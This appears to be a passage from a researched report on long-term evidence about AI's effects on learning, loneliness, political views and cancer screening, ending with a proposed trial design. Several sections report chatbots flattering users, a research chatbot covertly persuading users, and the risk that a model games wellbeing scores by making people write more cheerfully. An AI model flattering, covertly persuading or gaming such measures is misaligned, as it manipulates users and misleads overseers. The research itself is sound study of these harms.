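| Shen and Tamkin | One session | None: same session |
| Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues | One class | One week |
| Barcaui | A period of coursework | 45 days |
| Oreopoulos and Low | Up to two school years | No fixed delay: tests came each term, and some students were still practising |
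| Liu, Sweet and colleagues | One semester | None: grades covered the same semester |
| Budzyń and colleagues | About three months | None: doctors were still using AI on other days |

The longest delay in these trials was 45 days, about an eighth of the year that the school in the invented example would wait for its exam. By comparison, researchers followed the children in Project STAR's small classes for about twenty years. None of the AI trials shows whether people who learned with AI are more or less capable years later.

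We can only roughly guess from past fade-out how much of these effects will last. If the Tennessee gain halves within a year, as gains from school programmes often do, about 0.03 or 0.04 SD will remain. A loss might also fade once students practise without AI again. But most will keep using AI after a study ends, so the same small loss could recur every week.

Some studies cover longer periods, but they did not assign AI use at random. FutureEd describes *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses nearly three years of data from a mathematics website. Students' behaviour changed only on problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot, and the change disappeared under supervision. This pattern is hard to explain without AI, although the researchers could not see what else was on the students' screens. *The 50 Percent Problem* summarises a Chinese study in which about half of all students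 came to outsource their homework entirely between 2023 and 2025, and scores on high-stakes exams fell by 18%. Any school would notice a loss that large, but the study has to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in those two years. A commentator's summary is not enough to judge whether it did.

### Does unaided skill matter if the AI stays?

In all these trials, a worse result without AI counts as a harm, which could reasonably be disputed. People rarely multiply long numbers by hand now, and few regret it. If a programmer will always have an assistant, her work with it may be the outcome that matters, since she will never need what a quiz without it measures.

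For a skill that people use only to get a job done, the answer depends partly on how often they will have to manage alone. Take an invented hospital where doctors found adenomas in 28% of examinations before they had AI. They now find them in 32% with it and 22% without it. If the AI is available for a share $q$ of examinations, the overall rate is

$$32q + 22(1-q)$$

This is above 28% whenever $q$ is more than 0.6. If the AI runs nine days in ten, the rate is 31%, so patients are better off on average even though the doctors have lost skill. If it runs every other day, the rate is 27% and patients are worse off on average. The average also does not reflect the risk that a fault in widely used software could leave many hospitals without the AI on the same day.

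People may also need the skill while the AI is running, to notice its mistakes. An earlier version of *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, draws a comparison with US aviation regulators, who advised pilots to use the autopilot less so that they could still fly safely when it failed. The argument is weaker where the AI seldom errs or where people are bad at spotting its errors. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (de Jong, 2026) cites an experiment in which access to a language model did not improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did better than they did. Doctors who can't tell when to trust a model may not reliably catch its mistakes.

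The case for unaided skill is strongest for students. Liu, Christian and colleagues accept that a calculator can do fractions, but argue that a child who never masters them will struggle with algebra. The student then also loses everything the skill would have helped her learn later. Marks in required later courses, such as those at the Air Force Academy, can measure that loss, which a test of fractions would miss.

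Hints may only partly prevent dependence. De Jong warns that people who think carefully only when a system prompts them may come to depend on the prompts, and students could come to depend in the same way on a tutor that always supplies the next question. The school should therefore withdraw both version A's solutions and version B's hints before it tests anyone.

The school could also set two exams a year later, one with AI and one without. If students who used B do better on both, the school doesn't need to decide which skill matters more. If students who used A do better with AI but worse without it, the school has to judge how often its students will need to work without AI, and whether they will take later courses that build on what they didn't learn.

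## 2025 to 2026: following AI users over time, and designing studies that reach years

AI systems may also slowly change how lonely people are, what they believe and how well they control their AI use. Researchers have followed chatbot users for several weeks, and in one case for a year, to look for these changes. They usually randomised how the chatbot behaved, but users largely chose how much to talk to it. Most of these studies therefore contain both randomised results and correlations with heavy use, which can support different conclusions.

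### Four weeks of voice and text

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. Four of the eleven researchers worked at OpenAI.

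In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used voice ended up less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, though heavy use removed the advantage. In an updated summary on the MIT Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of either assignment.

The March analysis compared people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot each day, which can create a difference where none exists. Being assigned the expressive voice instead of text had raised that time from 4.4 minutes a day to 6.2. Someone who talked for six minutes was therefore unusually keen for a text user but typical for a voice user. If keen users tend to become lonelier for other reasons, voice will look better than text in this comparison even if it has no effect. Comparing patients who have the same surrogate value causes the same problem. It is unclear whether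 this explains the changed result.

The updated summary still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. In the March version, they were lonelier, saw other people less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. The researchers adjusted for people's starting scores, but not for what happened during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more.

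The trial is only a weak test of whether extra use does harm. The expressive voice raised use by almost two minutes a day without a detectable effect on loneliness, but that is a small increase. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one at all made people more or less lonely.

### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, found that a chatbot's behaviour affected how users experienced human interaction. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either used no chatbot or discussed personal matters with one every other day. The researchers randomly chose whether the chatbot agreed with the user, stayed neutral or challenged the user's views.

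People with the agreeable chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and felt more understood than those with the neutral one. But they rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots, and 54.6% chose the agreeable one as the one they most wanted to keep using.

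So a company that chose by immediate ratings, or let users pick, would have favoured the version that left people slightly less satisfied with their friends and families. The researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory. They took it while people were still using the chatbot, so the loss might fade once people stop or grow if they continue for years.

Ibrahim and colleagues think that people became less satisfied because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as their friends did. In their statistical model, the narrower gap between chatbot and friends accounts for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. But nobody randomised how understood people felt, so this explanation rests on a correlation within the trial.

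In one of their shorter experiments, after a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot, people expected that making a friend, partner or relative understand them would take 0.18 SD more effort. This expectation might work as an early surrogate for later satisfaction, but researchers would have to compare the two across many kinds of chatbot behaviour to find out.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

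A short test can also exaggerate a long-term effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

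Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about zero to 0.069), while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The main difference was how often people saw the arguments. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But rarity does not fully explain the weaker effect. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who saw its arguments by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect of assignment by 0.51, as with Tennessee's preschool lottery, gives an effect of only about 0.07 SD on the people it reached. A passing mention seems to persuade much less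 than a full conversation.

The timing also favoured the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were already weeks old. In a side experiment, conversations that praised social media shifted opinion by 0.168 SD at first, and 0.101 SD of that shift remained three weeks later. If the open conversation's effect faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.22 SD after three weeks, six times the covert effect.

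To forecast harm over months, an evaluator therefore needs to know both how often a behaviour occurs in ordinary use and how strongly it affects people. The trial also shows that users' discontent may not show up in usage data. People in the covert group were more likely to think the chatbot was biased, and they were 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it. Yet they sent about as many messages as the others, perhaps because the researchers paid everyone to have at least ten conversations a week.

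### One year later

The longest of these studies began as a five-week experiment in 2024. Researchers asked 89 people to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for social and emotional purposes, while another 60 carried on as usual. Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed them again a year later for *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* and got answers from 114 of the 149.

They found no significant differences between the original groups in loneliness, attitudes to AI or problematic use (use that a person struggles to control and that interferes with the rest of their life). However, the groups had only 69 and 45 people, so the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least about 0.54 standard deviations. A much smaller effect could still matter, so this result is only slightly reassuring.

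The main finding is that people who said in 2024 that they used AI for company or escape scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale of problematic use a year later. This correlation could help a company notice who might need support, but it doesn't show that AI caused the problem. Nobody measured problematic use in 2024, so some people may have had it already.

In Suh and colleagues' survey, problematic use was most strongly linked to using AI to manage feelings. The questions may explain part of this link, because the original scale counts turning to AI to relieve anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use.

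Serious problems were rare, with only 7 of the 114 scoring above the middle of the scale. But the 35 people who didn't answer were younger and more impulsive, and 74% of them had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who answered. If people like them are more prone to problematic use, the survey missed some of the worst cases.

### Waiting for the cancers that screening missed

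Researchers evaluating AI in Swedish breast cancer screening waited for a slower outcome. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas.

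The benefit looked promising early on. Among the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. They also had 44% less reading to do. But finding more cancers helps women only if it prevents something worse, so the researchers followed them for two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next one. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the numbers:

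| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had planned to accept AI if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and they could. This is good evidence that AI reduced radiologists' work without missing many more cancers, but weak evidence that it prevents interval cancers. News reports nevertheless presented the 12% as an established reduction.

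With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. The other 65 may be cancers that would have been found later. Some may be cases of *overdiagnosis*, cancers that grow so slowly they would never have caused the woman any problems. She then receives treatment she didn't need.

Overdiagnosis would also inflate AI's *sensitivity*, the share of all cancers that screening catches, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. If all 65 were harmless, leaving them out would reduce the figure for AI to 273 of 355, or 77%. That is an extreme assumption. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they began, which is somewhat reassuring because confined cancers are more likely to be harmless.

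The next round of screening could help to settle the question, because if AI found cancers early, fewer should turn up among the same women. Ideally, radiologists would read both groups' mammograms the same way in that round, as Google showed both groups the same advertisements at the end of its long experiments.

Only data on deaths can show whether using AI in breast screening helps women live longer. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the breast imaging specialist Ignacio Miranda Gómez describes lower mortality as a potential benefit and notes that the researchers did not evaluate long-term outcomes. A trial designed to detect a difference in deaths might be impractically large. If 2 in 1,000 women would die of breast cancer within ten years, and AI prevented a tenth of those deaths, researchers would need about 740,000 women in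 each group for an 80% chance of detecting the reduction. They will probably have to combine data on interval cancers and later rounds of screening with existing knowledge of how early treatment affects survival.

### Trials, field data and simulated users

Mitchell and colleagues proposed in August 2026 that language researchers should build measures of how chatbot users change, collect conversations over long periods, and use both to train safer models. They compare three ways to get the evidence:

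| Method | Main advantage | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | Can show that a chatbot's behaviour caused a change | People drop out or act differently because researchers are watching; most trials last only weeks |
| Field data from ordinary users | Natural behaviour, many people and long periods | Can't establish causes; companies own most of the data; conversations may reveal more than people agreed to share |
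| Simulated users | Can test dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it | Become unrealistic over long periods; reproduce stereotypes; can't reveal unknown kinds of harm |

They also want software to estimate people's psychological state from what they write, which would be cheaper than repeated questionnaires. The software would have to account for timing, because ten mentions of depression in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks may be a sign of worsening health. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such estimates can be wrong, since people may have problems they don't mention. Training a chatbot on these estimates would add another risk, because it could raise its score by getting people to write more cheerfully without making them feel any better.

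ImpactBench, released in October 2026, uses simulated users. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had ten models hold 48,540 conversations and scored them against 809 measures of good or bad behaviour. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests for good behaviour, but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1% of tests for harm. When experts reviewed a sample, their majority verdict matched the automated judge's 83.3% of the time.

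Despite its name, ImpactBench measures what models do, not what happens to people. For example, it counts guiding a student towards her own solution as good, and doing the task for her without teaching as bad. The school's version B would therefore probably score better than version A before any student had sat an exam. The prediction that guidance helps students learn more comes from earlier research, so the score is only as reliable as that research.

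In their earlier paper on harms from repeated interaction, Ibrahim and colleagues suggested using experiments with people to establish which behaviours cause harm, and then testing new models for those behaviours. A slow trial could thus provide the evidence for a quick benchmark, so researchers would not have to repeat the trial for every model.

### Why long studies are hard to run

Developers often replace a chatbot before a long study of it can finish. The Swedish trial took nearly five years, from enrolling its first women in April 2021 to publishing its main result in January 2026. In the *EUDAIMONIA* tests of social behaviour, such as whether a chatbot flatters users or poses as human, the share of rules broken by xAI's Grok models fell in 19 months from 67.3%, the highest of any model tested, to 13.8%, the lowest. The rate for three Claude Opus models changed much less, from 30.8%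 to 28.6% between February and September 2026. A finding about an old model may therefore still apply to its successor, but researchers have to check whether it does.

People in the comparison group may also use AI, which makes the difference between the groups smaller. The number of people needed to detect that difference rises with the square of the factor by which it shrinks. In the covert persuasion trial, assignment changed exposure for only about half of the people, and detecting an average effect half as large takes four times as many people.

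Participants also drop out of studies. Velez and colleagues lost 19% of theirs in about two months, and Suh and colleagues lost 23% in a year, so a loss of 40% over several years is plausible.

Finally, researchers outside AI companies can't easily get records of what people ask chatbots, or change how a popular chatbot behaves. Some work with a company, as Fang and colleagues did. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot instead, but had to pay people to use it. Mitchell and colleagues mention a third option, asking users to donate their own conversations.

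### How many people?

Suppose researchers compare two groups of $n$ people each. The standard error of the difference, measured in SDs, is $\sqrt{2/n}$. For a result to be significant at the 5% level, it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Rearranging gives

$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2}{\text{effect}^2}$$

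| True effect | People per group | If 40% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 SD | 392 | about 650 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,568 | about 2,610 |
| 0.05 SD | about 6,270 | about 10,450 |

An effect of 0.05 SD is a sensible target, because childhood programmes have adult effects of about that size. The last column divides the sample size by 0.6 to allow for attrition. Recruiting the extra people restores the trial's precision but does not remove any bias that attrition causes.

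Researchers need fewer participants if they measure the outcome at the start of a study as well as at the end. If the earlier score has a correlation of $r$ with the final one, adjusting for it multiplies the number needed by $1 - r^2$. The covert persuasion trial had 1,154 people in one group and 1,412 in the other, so its standard error without adjustment should have been about 0.040 SD. It was 0.018, most likely because the researchers adjusted for people's earlier opinions. A reduction that large would need a correlation of about 0.9 between earlier and later opinions. The trial could therefore detect an effect of 0.05 SD with about 2,600 people instead of 12,500.

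Exam marks a year apart are probably less closely related than opinions a few weeks apart. If the correlation between the marks were 0.7, researchers would need about 3,200 students per group, and would have to recruit about 5,330 per group if 40% dropped out. That is too many for one school, but several large districts could recruit them together.

### A staged design for the study helper

The design below is a proposal that nobody has yet run. It is for a group of districts that want to know whether version B, which gives hints first, teaches more than version A, which gives full solutions on request.

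The districts randomise the behaviour rather than the model. When a new model comes out, both groups get it on the same day, with the model instructed to give hints first in one group and solutions in the other. The trial remains useful after the first model is retired because the question about hints still matters. Before each change, researchers run simulated conversations to check that the two versions still behave differently. This catches drift, in which the versions gradually become alike and the trial finds no difference for that reason alone. Some effects may still depend on the model, especially if an early one makes mistakes. Enrolling new students each year would show whether the result changes.

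Researchers should randomise students individually if they can keep classmates from swapping versions. Randomising whole classes would avoid swapping but make the results less precise. If classes have 25 students and a tenth of the variation in marks lies between classes, the trial needs 3.4 times as many students for the same precision (1 + 24 × 0.1). Researchers also ask all students what other AI they use. Otherwise, they might conclude that hints don't work when the students given hints were getting solutions from another chatbot.

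A comparison group then stays in place after the early results arrive, to catch harm that takes longer to appear. In a large programme, this group could be a randomly chosen 10% of students, while the other 90% move to the version that looks better. Detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take about 34,800 students in total, but only about 3,500 of them would have the version that seems worse.

Before the first lesson, the researchers register the unaided exam a year later as their one main outcome, along with how they will analyse it. This stops them from picking the most flattering result afterwards. They also name any groups they will examine separately, such as students who are already behind. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* points out that an average can hide a harmed group, but a poorly planned search through many groups can produce false findings.

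They also register three forecasts: one based only on the students' ratings, one on a test in the first week, and one on a surrogate index that combines several early measures. When the exam results arrive, everyone can see which forecast was closest. This catches a misleading surrogate before anyone relies on it for the next decision. Ten such trials, each of a different behaviour, could begin to validate a surrogate.

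Students take unaided tests, with both versions switched off, before the trial, on the day of a lesson, six weeks later, at the end of the year, and one and two years after that. The same-day test detects assistance that students mistake for learning, the six-week test detects methods that only help at first, and the later tests detect benefits that fade or reverse. Taking a test also improves memory, so giving everyone every test could help both groups and hide the difference between them. Each student therefore takes the first test, the main exam and one of the others, chosen at random. After the exam, researchers can ask for hindsight ratings, mainly to find problems that nobody thought to test for.

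Before they know which version the student will get, families decide whether researchers can link the results to school records. Otherwise, the version could influence who agrees. The records show later marks and course choices even for students who skip the researchers' tests, so researchers can use them to check whether attrition has distorted the comparison. A university or public body should hold the linked data so that the company can't suppress an unwelcome result.

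An independent board watches for harm and can stop the trial. If it checks the results five times at even intervals, using the 5% level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% even if the versions are equally good. To reduce that risk, the board could require a difference of three standard errors, which is about 0.054 SD with 6,270 students per group. It should ignore the same-day test when deciding whether to stop, because a better method can look worse at first, as self-testing did. It also shouldn't stop early because one version looks good, since early gains often fade. A serious incident, such as a student coming to harm after a chatbot's advice, needs a separate rule that doesn't require a statistical difference.

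The districts would have useful results after six weeks and a first answer to their main question after a year. They would miss some effects, such as a change in what all students expect from schoolwork once AI is widespread, because that would affect both groups equally. If the two groups' exam scores did not differ, and the confidence interval was narrow enough to exclude any loss the districts cared about, they could reasonably choose the version that students liked more.
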